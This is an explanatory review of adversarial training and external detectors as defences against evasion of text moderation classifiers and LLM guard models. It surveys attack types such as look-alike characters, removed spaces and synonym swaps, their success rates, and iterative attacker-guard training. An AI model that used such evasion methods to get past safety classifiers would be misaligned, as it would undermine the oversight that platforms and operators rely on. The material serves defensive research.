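# Adversarial training and external detectors as defences against evasion of content moderation

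## Moderation classifiers, evasion and the two defences

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online service break its rules and what to do with those that do. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. In the first half of 2026, the video platform TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union, 94.1% of them without human review, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today. For text, the main software is a moderation classifier, a model that scores a text against a content rule and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold.

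Evasion means changing a prohibited text so that the classifier passes it while readers still understand it. Some users do this to keep their posts up, and it works because classifiers and people process text differently. Researchers have developed two main defences. Adversarial training retrains the classifier on altered texts, each with its correct label. An external detector is a separate model or test that checks whether someone altered a text, or whether a machine wrote it, while the classifier still determines whether the text is harmful.

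### One post, from score to action

When someone posts an insult aimed at an ethnic group, the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the post breaks the rule on hate speech. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P. The operator compares the score with a threshold it has tuned on labelled posts, according to how it weighs missed abuse against wrongful removals. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that at Facebook and Instagram one model makes the prediction, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

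Moderation systems often use more than one threshold. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech classifiers that could send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If the two thresholds are 0.60 and 0.95, the system removes an insult that scores 0.97, sends one that scores 0.80 to a reviewer, and leaves up one that scores 0.40. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse this double threshold in general terms and find that, beyond some point, widening the band of scores that goes to humans adds work but hardly any accuracy.

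Reviewers' time limits how many posts the middle band can hold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system in which software ranks posts by hatefulness score and moderators review as many from the top as their hours allow. A prohibited post can therefore go unreviewed because other posts rank above it, including many that are not hate speech. On average across languages, 38% of the tweets in the highest-scoring 0.5% were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

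An evader therefore only has to get a post's score below the threshold, not make the post look innocent to the classifier. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its rules for automatic labels, applies a self-harm label to images that score 0.96 or more. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) points out that a post just under such a threshold can go unlabelled however clear the violation is to a human. The same is true of thresholds on text scores. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence" before removing content. The aim was to reduce wrongful removals, but the change also meant that an alteration doesn't have to lower a post's score as much to avoid removal.

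### The classifiers in use in 2026

Many moderation classifiers are small BERT-type models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, and adjusts these vectors based on the surrounding words. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled posts until it outputs a usable score. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, call BERT models "still the most common and efficient classifiers". *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) gives some support for the claim about efficiency. It compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with two large commercial language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks such as sorting film reviews and news stories. The small models did as well or better, with much less delay and at much lower cost.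 However, none of the tasks was moderation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The newer type is the guard model, a language model that developers train to classify text as safe or unsafe and often use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. According to *Opir* (2026), Llama Guard pioneered the approach. Meta built it by fine-tuning a language model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on safety examples in six categories. The guard models that *TRACE* (2026) lists range from a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters to an OpenAI model with 20 billion. The OpenAI model takes the written policy as an input alongside the post, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. However, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do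 better. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested models that accept plain-language criteria on four hate speech datasets and found that supplying a dataset's own definition of hate speech did not reliably improve classification.

Operators can run the two types in sequence. For some subjects, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and a larger reasoning model to examine it. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which routine traffic goes to a small model and only uncertain cases go to a stronger one. If an alteration causes the small model to misclassify a post with high confidence, the post never reaches the larger model. The platform's moderation may therefore be only as hard to evade as the small classifier, however good the larger model is.

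AI is also taking over part of the human review stage. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems, with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions. Language models had replaced half of the company's human review requests by mid-2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. An altered post in the middle band therefore increasingly goes to a second model, which the alteration might also mislead, instead of to a person who could simply read it.

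### What counts as an altered text

The research literature calls an altered text an adversarial example, and it has a formal definition. Let F be the classifier, x the original text, y its correct label and x′ the changed text. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, give these conditions:

- F(x) = y: the classifier labels the original correctly.
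- F(x′) ≠ y: it labels the changed text wrongly.
- x ~ x′: a person perceives the two as the same, which for text means that they convey the same meaning.

The first condition rules out posts that the classifier missed anyway, since their writers had no reason to change them. The last rules out rewriting a threat as a pleasantry, which would pass the classifier but remove the threat.

Taken literally, the definition also covers an innocent post that the classifier flags after a small change. Evasion is the opposite case, in which a small change makes the classifier accept a prohibited post. The condition about meaning is the hardest to verify, because researchers who generate thousands of altered texts usually check them with another model instead of a human reader. On one of the two datasets that Furniturewala and Zubiaga used, only 19% of the alterations that fooled the classifier were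 similar enough to the original to pass such a check. A high attack success rate in a paper may therefore include many texts whose meaning has changed.

Attacks alter characters, words or whole sentences, and some combine these levels. Chai and colleagues collect results for each level. A character-level attack published in 2024 cut the accuracy of a hate speech classifier built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%. A word-level attack from 2023 reduced a misinformation classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 22.7%. At the sentence level, rewording fooled one hate speech classifier in 90.7% of attempts, while in another study a BERT misinformation classifier was fooled in only 15.7%. The damage evidently depends on both the attack and the classifier. These are older models, but the weakness remained in 2025, when Furniturewala and Zubiaga cut the accuracy of a BERT-type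 toxicity classifier from 93.4% to 46.5%.

A defence that works against attacks at one level may not work against attacks at another. Chai and colleagues object that existing methods typically guard a single level, so a classifier might be 90% accurate against some attacks and 10% accurate against others.

### Where the two defences sit

With no defence, the insult that scored 0.97 stays up if its writer alters it until the score drops to 0.40.

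Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. The operator adds altered texts, or altered internal representations such as shifted word vectors, to the training material and keeps the correct labels. If the training succeeds, the altered insult scores near 0.97 again. The rest of the flow stays the same, and scoring each post takes no more computation than before. Training takes more computation, however, and may make the classifier worse at ordinary posts.

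An external detector does not change the classifier. It can run beside the classifier and flag the insult as altered, so that the operator can send it to review despite the score of 0.40. If the detector runs first, it can pass the text to a restoration step, which tries to undo the suspected alterations before the classifier scores the result. Both arrangements require an extra model, and the operator has to decide how to treat flagged text. People misspell words, write in dialect and draft posts with chatbots without breaking any rule, so removing everything that a detector flags would punish many of them. Detectors of machine-generated text address a somewhat different worry, that classifiers trained on human writing may misjudge text from a language model even when nobody has tried to disguise it.

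The two defences can be combined. Chai and colleagues, for instance, use a language model to paraphrase each post in several ways, average the scores, and also apply adversarial training to the classifiers.

### Measuring a defence

A small example can define the usual measures. A test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 200 are prohibited and 800 are innocent. The classifier flags 180 of the prohibited posts and 40 of the innocent ones. An attacker then alters the 180 prohibited posts it caught, and 108 of them now pass.

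| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered texts classified correctly | (180 + 760) / 1,000 | 94% |
| True positive rate (recall) | Share of prohibited texts flagged | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent texts flagged | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked texts, correctly classified at first, that are misclassified after alteration | 108 / 180 | 60% |
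| Adversarial accuracy | Share of altered texts classified correctly | 72 / 180 | 40% |

For an external detector, the true and false positive rates refer to altered or machine-generated texts instead of prohibited ones.

Papers use different denominators. The after-attack accuracy that Chai and colleagues describe includes posts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If the test covers only the 200 prohibited posts, that accuracy is 72 out of 200, or 36%, instead of the 40% in the table. Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect what happens to a post. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that a model with strong classification metrics may behave poorly once its outputs are turned into actions. For example, an alteration that lowers the insult's score from 0.97 to 0.80 counts as a failed attack in a test with a single cut-off at 0.50, but on the platform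 it sends the post to a queue instead of having it removed instantly.

Platforms' own figures are of little use for measuring evasion. According to Social Media Today, TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. That figure covers only posts the system acted on, so posts that evade the classifier are not counted as errors.

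### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and calculate which small changes to a text would raise the model's error most. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used a white-box attack. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output. An ordinary user of a platform has only black-box access, unless anyone can download the model the platform runs, as they can with many guard models.

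An attack is known if the defenders used attacks of its kind to build or tune their defence, and new otherwise. Separately, an attacker is adaptive if they know of the defence and design the attack against it. A defence can do well on a new attack by luck, because the attack's designer never had that defence in mind, but it can't benefit from this luck against an adaptive attacker.

### The charge that both defences are reactive

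In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Furniturewala and Zubiaga call current defences "reactive rather than proactive". They accept that adversarial training and external detectors work against known alterations, but object that both require "continuously identifying new attack methods and retraining models against them" and are poorly suited to anticipating new attacks. Chai and colleagues likewise describe an arms race in which classifiers that withstand known attacks may still fail against new ones.

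The charge contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that what a defence learns from known attacks does not protect against new ones. The second is that the defence needs continual updating, which alone is less damaging because platforms retrain their classifiers anyway. Meta describes training as gradual and iterative because its policies change along with social norms and language. The need for updates becomes a serious objection if new attacks arrive faster than retraining can address them, or if a lot of abuse gets through before the classifier is retrained.

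The criticism also applies to some versions of the defences more than others. It clearly applies to a classifier retrained on the output of one attack program, but less obviously to training that shifts word vectors without imitating any particular attack, or to a detector that looks for text unlike ordinary writing. It may also apply to Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own alternative, which switches off the parts of a classifier that misfire on altered text, because they located those parts with a single attack method. A fair test would withhold an attack from the defenders while they build their defence, then measure adversarial accuracy on it. A harder test would let an adaptive attacker target the finished defence.

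## Training on machine-made attack examples

Researchers developed adversarial training for image classifiers and later applied it to text. In the strictest form, developers train a classifier against the worst alteration an attacker could make. Nobody can compute the worst alteration of a sentence, so most work on abusive text uses a method that needs less computation. A program attacks the classifier, and the developers retrain the classifier on the altered texts that evaded it. This sharply reduces the success of the attacks that supplied the examples and of very similar attacks. It helps less, and sometimes not at all, against other kinds of alteration.

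### The min-max objective

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. For a prohibited post with score p, a common loss is −ln p. The insult that scored 0.97 has a loss of 0.03. An alteration that lowers the score to 0.40 raises the loss to 0.92, and another that lowers the score to 0.10 raises the loss to 2.30.

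The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over F of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(F(x′), y) ]

Here F is the classifier, x a training text, y its label, S(x) the set of allowed alterations of x, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum represents the attacker's task, which is to find the allowed alteration with the highest loss. In the example, that is the one that scores 0.10. The outer minimum represents the developer's task, which is to choose the parameters that minimise the average of these worst losses. The formula doesn't specify a particular attack, so a classifier that scored every text in S(x) correctly would also resist attacks that nobody had invented yet, provided they stayed within S(x).

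Developers cannot apply this directly to text, because S(x) should contain every text that means the same as x, and there is no formula for sameness of meaning. The set is also enormous. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) notes that a word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places. There are therefore almost ten million ways to split each of ten six-letter words once, and splitting is only one kind of alteration. Word vectors are easier to search, because the gradient shows which small shift raises the loss most. The next section covers training of that kind.

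Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, use a simpler objective, which adds two losses together:

min over F of E[ L(F(x), y) + λ · L(F(A(x)), y) ]

A(x) is the altered text that an attack program produces from x, and λ sets how much altered texts count relative to ordinary ones. This objective has no inner maximum, so the classifier trains on whatever A produces. Its protection therefore depends on how closely A's output resembles later attacks.

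### From attack to retraining

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary labelled posts.
2. Run one or more attack programs on prohibited training posts that the classifier labels correctly.
3. Keep the altered texts that now pass, and give each the label of the post it came from.
4. Add these texts to the training set and train the classifier on the mixture.
5. Attack the retrained classifier, using test posts that played no part in the training.

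This falls short of the min-max objective partly because attack programs normally stop at the first alteration that works. With a cut-off of 0.50, a program may stop at a text that scores 0.48 even if another alteration would have scored 0.10, so the examples can be much milder than the worst case.

The examples also become outdated after retraining. Each one exploits a weakness of the original classifier, and retraining may fix that weakness while leaving others or creating new ones. The last step therefore has to be a new attack on the retrained model, because a test that only reuses the old altered texts can't find weaknesses specific to that model. An operator can also repeat the whole cycle, but must run the attacks again each time.

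### When an alteration removes the abuse

Giving an altered post the original's label assumes that the post is still abusive. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *TaeBench*. They ran 25 attack programs on toxic posts from two datasets and collected about 937,000 altered texts. Human raters judged 88.5% of a random sample of 200 to be toxic. In one non-toxic result, a complaint about incompetent idiots running Seattle had become a remark about capable geeks running it. Some of the other non-toxic texts may never have been toxic, because some of the original posts were mislabelled.

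Such texts inflate attack success rates and also do harm in training. If the sentence about capable geeks enters the training set as toxic, the classifier learns to flag a harmless remark. Most of this risk comes from swapping words. Bespalov and colleagues noticed that when their program took replacement words from a language model's predictions, the new phrases sometimes weren't toxic. Misspellings carry less of this risk because readers mentally correct them.

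Zhu and colleagues responded by removing duplicates, ungrammatical texts and texts that a model rated as unnatural. They then kept only the texts that two other models both classified as toxic. About 265,000 texts remained, 28% of the original collection. Raters judged 94.2% of a new sample toxic. Because the samples contained only 200 texts each, the true improvement could be considerably smaller or larger than six points.

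The filter for naturalness may also discard useful examples. Zhu and colleagues told their raters to consider whether a text's writer seemed to have replaced characters to disguise the meaning. Many real evaders do this, so a filter trained on these ratings could remove texts that resemble real evasion.

### Amazon's tests on tweets and comments

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested the procedure on three toxicity classifiers. A BERT model sorted tweets into harmless, offensive and hateful. Two models based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, one with a single toxic label and the other with several. The attack combined character changes with synonym substitutions, and the researchers reran it on each retrained model. The ranges in the table cover two variants of the attack, which differ in how they choose the word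 to change.

| Classifier | Adversarial training | Attack success rate | Macro F1 | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 71.5–72.2% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| Tweets | The attack used in the test | 11.2–22.0% | 0.738–0.740 | 0.719–0.723 |
| Tweets | Five other attacks | 6.1–8.3% | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| Comments, single label | None | 99.3% | 0.823 | 0.794 |
| Comments, single label | The attack used in the test | 60.3% | 0.823 | 0.811 |
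| Comments, several labels | None | 98.8% | 0.587 | 0.515 |
| Comments, several labels | The attack used in the test | 71.7% | 0.594 | 0.535 |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged posts that belong to the class. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A macro score is the unweighted average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The most striking result is for the tweet classifier that trained on five other attacks. Bespalov and colleagues call the test attack "unseen" for this model because other programs produced its training examples. However, their appendix shows that the test attack replaces words with synonyms, inserts, deletes and swaps characters, and substitutes look-alike characters, all of which also occur in the training attacks. One of the five training programs combines all these changes, as the test attack does.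 The test attack is therefore a known attack by the definition given earlier, and the result shows that protection carries over to another mixture of familiar alterations. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that shared patterns explain this.

Training on five attacks also gave better protection than training on the test attack itself. The variety of attacks may be the reason, but the five-attack model also trained on more altered texts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

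That model gained protection against attacks but did worse on ordinary tweets, where its macro recall fell by 0.069. The drop could be serious for the rarest class, hateful tweets, of which the test set had only 145. If the whole loss fell on that class, its recall would have dropped by about 21 percentage points, or some 30 tweets. Bespalov and colleagues don't break the figure down by class, so the loss may be spread more evenly. Different thresholds might also restore part of the recall, because the area under the curve, which measures how well the scores rank posts regardless of the threshold, hardly changed (from 0.935 to 0.932).

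Training worked much less well on Wikipedia comments. Even after the two classifiers trained on the same attack, it succeeded against them in 60% and 72% of cases. Training did make the attack harder to carry out. For the single-label classifier, the average number of queries to the model rose from 48 to 104 per attack, and the share of words changed rose from 6.8% to 13.0%. More changes make a post harder to read, which matters to an attacker who wants an audience. Still, the tweet results alone give too favourable a picture of the method.

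The choice of model can matter as much as this kind of training. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked two undefended classifiers trained on the same Wikipedia comments. The attack succeeded on 67.9% of texts with BERT and 32.6% with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. On another dataset the rates were much closer, at 69.1% for BERT and 60.8% for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's advantage is not dependable either.

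### A larger collection of attack examples

Zhu and colleagues retrained two classifiers, DistilBERT and the open-source toxicity model detoxify, on their collection. To test whether the filtering helped, they also trained on an unfiltered random sample of the same size. A third set of altered texts came from harmless posts that the attack programs had changed until a classifier flagged them. The table gives the share of altered toxic texts that each model missed and the share of altered harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

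| Training data added | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | detoxify: toxic missed | detoxify: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered toxic texts | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered toxic texts | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered toxic and harmless texts, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Filtering made little difference to robustness. It lowered DistilBERT's misses by two points, while detoxify did slightly better without it. Filtering helped slightly on ordinary comments, where DistilBERT's F1 was 80.4% with filtered texts and 79.2% with unfiltered ones, compared with 81.4% with no attack examples. Adversarial training evidently still works when one in ten training labels is wrong. For an operator who already has a large pool of altered texts, careful filtering looks more useful for testing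 than for training.

The fall from 75.0% to 14.6% should be interpreted more cautiously. The same 25 programs produced the training and test texts, so the "unseen attacks" against which Zhu and colleagues report robustness were new texts from programs already used in training. The researchers also made all the texts in advance by attacking three other classifiers, and did not attack the retrained models directly.

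The Amazon tests suggest that fresh attacks could succeed much more often. A DistilBERT model trained on the same Wikipedia comments and on one attack still failed against 60% of fresh attacks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different amounts and mixtures of training examples. Still, 14.6% is a better estimate of the success rate for someone who reuses old disguises than for someone who tries new ones on the current classifier.

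Both models also began to flag more harmless texts when the altered texts they trained on were all labelled toxic. They probably learned to treat the alteration itself as a sign of toxicity. Adding an equal number of altered harmless texts reversed most of this increase, with hardly any loss of robustness. The figures for detoxify are based on few texts, though. They match counts of 2, 30, 29 and 5 out of 126, the number of altered harmless tweets available for testing, although the table's caption names the larger Wikipedia set.

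Balancing toxic and harmless examples also takes a lot of computing. Attacking the single-label Wikipedia classifier took Zhu and colleagues about 30 hours of computing for the toxic posts and more than 400 for the harmless ones. Only 4% of the altered harmless texts then passed the filters, so the researchers had to repeat those texts in the training set to reach equal numbers.

### Where the training fails

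A defence can fail even against the kind of alteration it trained on. Gröndahl and colleagues showed this in 2018 with seven combinations of hate speech classifier and dataset, all older than BERT. They tried six simple alterations on each and added altered copies of the training texts, harmless ones included. One of their classifiers, a neural network that treated each word as a unit, shows the range of outcomes. Its F1 on hateful tweets was 0.70 before any attack:

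| Alteration | After the attack | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in place of letters | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Random typing errors | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| All spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The differences come from how many variants a word can have. A fixed substitution of digits gives each word one altered form, which the classifier can learn. Random errors give a long word many forms, and training covers only some of them. Removing the spaces turns the entire post into one unknown word, and adding it to the training set helps only if somebody later posts exactly the same text. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "does not completely mitigate the attacks".

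Two classifiers that read characters instead of words recovered fully from the removal of spaces, so the other models failed because of how they divided up text. BERT-type models break an unfamiliar string into smaller known parts, which should make their failures less complete.

Adversarial training can even make a classifier more vulnerable to the kind of attack it was trained on. One classifier scored 0.45 on hateful tweets with harmless words appended, and only 0.30 after training on such texts. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this drop to the dataset, in which hateful tweets were a small minority. The classifier probably learned to associate the appended words with the other, much larger classes.

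*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) comes closer to the fair test described earlier, in which developers don't see the attack in advance. It concerns spam in text messages, not abuse, but the classifier is again BERT. The researchers trained one version only on messages with inserted characters and compared it with a version trained on the full range of attacks. The first version was at most 2.3 points worse on five other attacks of the same family, 4.0 points worse on reordered text and 19.8 points worse on look-alike characters. The researchers call the protection "class-bounded", meaning that it extends to attacks of the same family but not reliably to others.

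Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar limit in models that score texts for search engines and for the training of chatbots. Training on character and word edits helped against other edits, but rarely against text that an attacker had inserted. In one type of search model, inserted sentences succeeded in 21.1% of cases before training and in 23.0% after training on simple edits. Training on insertions reduced this to 0.2%, but did not improve resistance to edits. Combining methods usually worked best, and ordinary performance often improved slightly. However, 81–95% of editing attacks still succeeded against the combined search model when the attacker could try more than 100,000 altered versions of a text.

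Tamber and colleagues found that models look safer than they are when the attacker gets few attempts, so the number of attempts matters when interpreting any of these results. It may partly explain the low figures in *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* (Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2025), where word substitutions fooled a BERT-type classifier in only 10–15% of attempts, compared with 87–88% for an older kind of neural network. The attacker had a limited number of queries, and the BERT-type model read only the first 30 or so word parts of each input, which left fewer places to attack. The paper's abstract states that adversarial training can improve robustness, but the study reports no experiment on this.

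*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, suggests that simple alterations remain a problem. The classifier's training data included look-alike characters and digits in place of letters, yet both were among its main remaining failures, along with words broken up by spaces.

### Guard models

Guard models have the same weakness as smaller classifiers. The first Llama Guard, from 2023, missed 77% of the altered Wikipedia comments in tests by Zhu and colleagues. It also missed 44% of the toxic comments before the attack programs altered them, so the alterations explain only part of the failure.

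Since 2025, several groups have generated new attacks throughout a guard model's training. This is closer to the min-max objective than a single round of attacks, because each new attack targets the current model. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) sets this up as a two-player game in which a generator learns to write texts that the guard model misclassifies, the guard model trains on those texts, and the cycle repeats. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to steer the generator towards difficult examples, and reports that small guard models trained this way can match or surpass larger ones at moderation.

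*DARWIN* (2026) starts from Qwen3Guard and gives an attack program a limited number of attempts at each prompt in a training batch. The program disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the guard model doesn't learn to treat disguise as a sign of harm. The same remedy reduced detoxify's false alarms.

Alternating rounds may stop helping quite early. In *FORK* (2026), an attacker and a guardrail for AI agents took four turns each. After two updates, the guardrail had cut the average attack success rate by 64 points compared with no guardrail. Later updates did not improve on this, and average success stayed between 33% and 38%. Each time the attacker trained again, its success rate against the guardrail it faced rose by 1.6 to 4.7 points. These figures come from the 65 cases used in training, so they are weak evidence about new cases, and guarding an agent is a different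 task from moderating posts. Still, they are a reason not to assume that more rounds will eventually fix every weakness. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes another guard model, lists robustness against new and adaptive attacks as future work.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, avoid copied labels by generating paraphrases of a chatbot's response and training the guard model to give the whole group similar scores. The method addresses the same sensitivity to wording, although the paraphrases aren't attacks because nobody selects them for fooling the model. They sorted responses by their original score into confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe, and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in each group. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the plain average of the three rates fell from 44.5% to 24.7% after training, and accuracy on a standard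 test rose by two points. Before training, the rates differed widely between groups, at 83% for ambiguous responses and only 0.25% for confidently safe ones.

But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. The small version of Google's ShieldGemma became far more consistent, with the same average falling from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%. The target score matters too. When Pinneri and Louizos pulled each group towards its average score, the models drifted towards calling everything safe.

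They also tested styles not used in training, such as legal jargon, and concluded that the improvement carries over, but their figures only partly support this. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 58.3% to 37.0% among responses that the larger Llama Guard had confidently labelled unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% among those it had confidently labelled safe. For moderation, this would mean fewer evasions but more false alarms.

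Retraining on ordinary moderation data does not replace training on attack examples. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, fine-tuned three small language models on moderation data from real platforms and tested them against an attacker that kept rewriting posts until they passed. Attack success fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two. A platform that regularly retrains on new labelled posts can therefore keep up with changes in policy and vocabulary but still be easy to evade.

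Attack programs produce only the kinds of alteration that their designers think of or their generator models output. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that instead collects its failures from live traffic, with a small amount of human confirmation, and retrains on them. The paper criticises an earlier design that relied on a separate classifier to find a guardrail's failures, because an attack that the classifier also misses never reaches the training set.

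## Training against shifts in the model's word vectors

Developers can train a classifier adversarially by shifting its word vectors, instead of using an attack program to alter the text. The main uncertainty is how well this protects against text that somebody has actually altered.

A gradient shows how the loss changes when a number in the input changes slightly. Text can't change slightly in this sense, because a BERT-type model receives each word as one or more entries from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word parts, with nothing between them. But the model first looks up a word vector for each entry, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard BERT model) that can each change by any amount. Developers can therefore calculate which small shift in the vectors would raise the loss fastest, and train the classifier to give the right answer despite that shift.

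### The fast gradient method

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this technique from images to text. Let s be the word vectors of a post, joined into one long list, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The shift is

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, so r always has length ε. The formula follows from treating the loss as a straight line near s. A shift r then raises the loss by about g · r, and among all shifts no longer than ε, the one that points along g raises it most, by ε‖g‖. If g were (3, 4), its length would be 5. With ε = 0.1, the shift would be (0.06, 0.08), and the loss would rise by about 0.5. For a post of 20 word parts, BERT's list has 15,360 numbers, but the calculation is the same.

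The classifier then trains on both versions, with the same label:

min over F of E[ L(F(s), y) + L(F(s + r), y) ]

Training recalculates r at every step for the current state of the model. The examples therefore never become outdated, as stored attack texts do.

Miyato and colleagues also had to rescale the word vectors to a standard size, because the model could otherwise learn vectors so long that a shift of length ε hardly mattered. Random shifts of the same length worked less well than adversarial ones, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

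"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" proposes training on shifted word vectors to improve accuracy on ordinary text. It does not offer the method as a defence, because a shifted vector "does not map to any word" and an attacker presumably can't reach the word vectors. On film reviews, a related version that needs no labels cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

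Hate speech researchers later adopted the method, partly for robustness. Tran, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *HABERTOR*, trained a classifier on 1.4 million comments from Yahoo News and Yahoo Finance and let it learn a separate shift size for each dimension of the vectors. Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025), in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, classified Bengali YouTube comments with a variant that moves every number in the vectors by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This added only 10–15% to training time. F1 on ordinary comments usually changed by about a point or less, sometimes for the worse, though one model gained 5.2 points. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the method made their model more resilient to typing errors and informal language, but they did not test it on altered text.

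### One step or many

A single step finds the worst shift only if the loss really does rise in a straight line. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so multi-step methods take several smaller steps and recalculate it after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ )

Here δₜ is the shift after t steps, α is the length of each step and g(δₜ) is the gradient at the shifted vectors. Π shortens the result to length ε if it is longer. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) made this procedure more efficient by using the parameter gradients from every step, not just the last, in a single update of the model. It raised BERT's average score on a set of ordinary language tests from 78.3 to 79.4.

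In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested robustness more strictly by attacking each defended model afresh. They used three attack programs that mainly replace words, and compared several ways of training BERT to classify news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment. FreeLB++ is their version of FreeLB without the limit ε. The table shows the share of all test texts that each model still classified correctly, as a range across the three attacks.

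| Training | News: clean accuracy | News: after attack | Reviews: clean accuracy | Reviews: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1–27.2% | 92.1% | 5.3–10.3% |
| Attack examples added | 94.4% | 38.6–43.3% | 91.9% | 7.4–19.0% |
| Multi-step shifts | 94.7% | 24.8–39.4% | 93.2% | 18.9–26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6–43.9% | 93.0% | 21.7–29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 41.8–55.9% | 93.2% | 39.9–45.3% |

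This is good evidence that shifting vectors can protect against real word changes without reducing accuracy on clean texts. FreeLB++ did better than training on attack examples in five of the six comparisons, even though it had not seen altered texts in advance. But about half the texts still ended up with the wrong label, and Li and colleagues had limited how many words the attacker could change and how many queries it could make.

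Much of the improvement came from allowing longer shifts. When Li and colleagues raised the limit ε from 0.01 to 0.1 in plain multi-step training, accuracy after a synonym attack rose from 21.8% to 43.6%. Adding steps improved FreeLB++'s robustness up to 30 steps and its accuracy on clean text up to 5, after which each declined.

Each step also requires another pass through the model, so 30 steps make training far slower, and this matters more as models grow. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, used FreeLB on a small model but left it out when training a larger one because of the extra computation.

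### Why a shifted vector need not be a real text

The vocabulary is about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, so a small shift from one of these points usually ends where there is no word. Many steps can bring the vector close to another word, but that word may have a different meaning. According to *SemRoDe* (2024), this happens with FreeLB++, and too many such substitutions make the training less effective. The shifted version keeps the original label whatever it now resembles, so it can be mislabelled, like the examples from attack programs described earlier.

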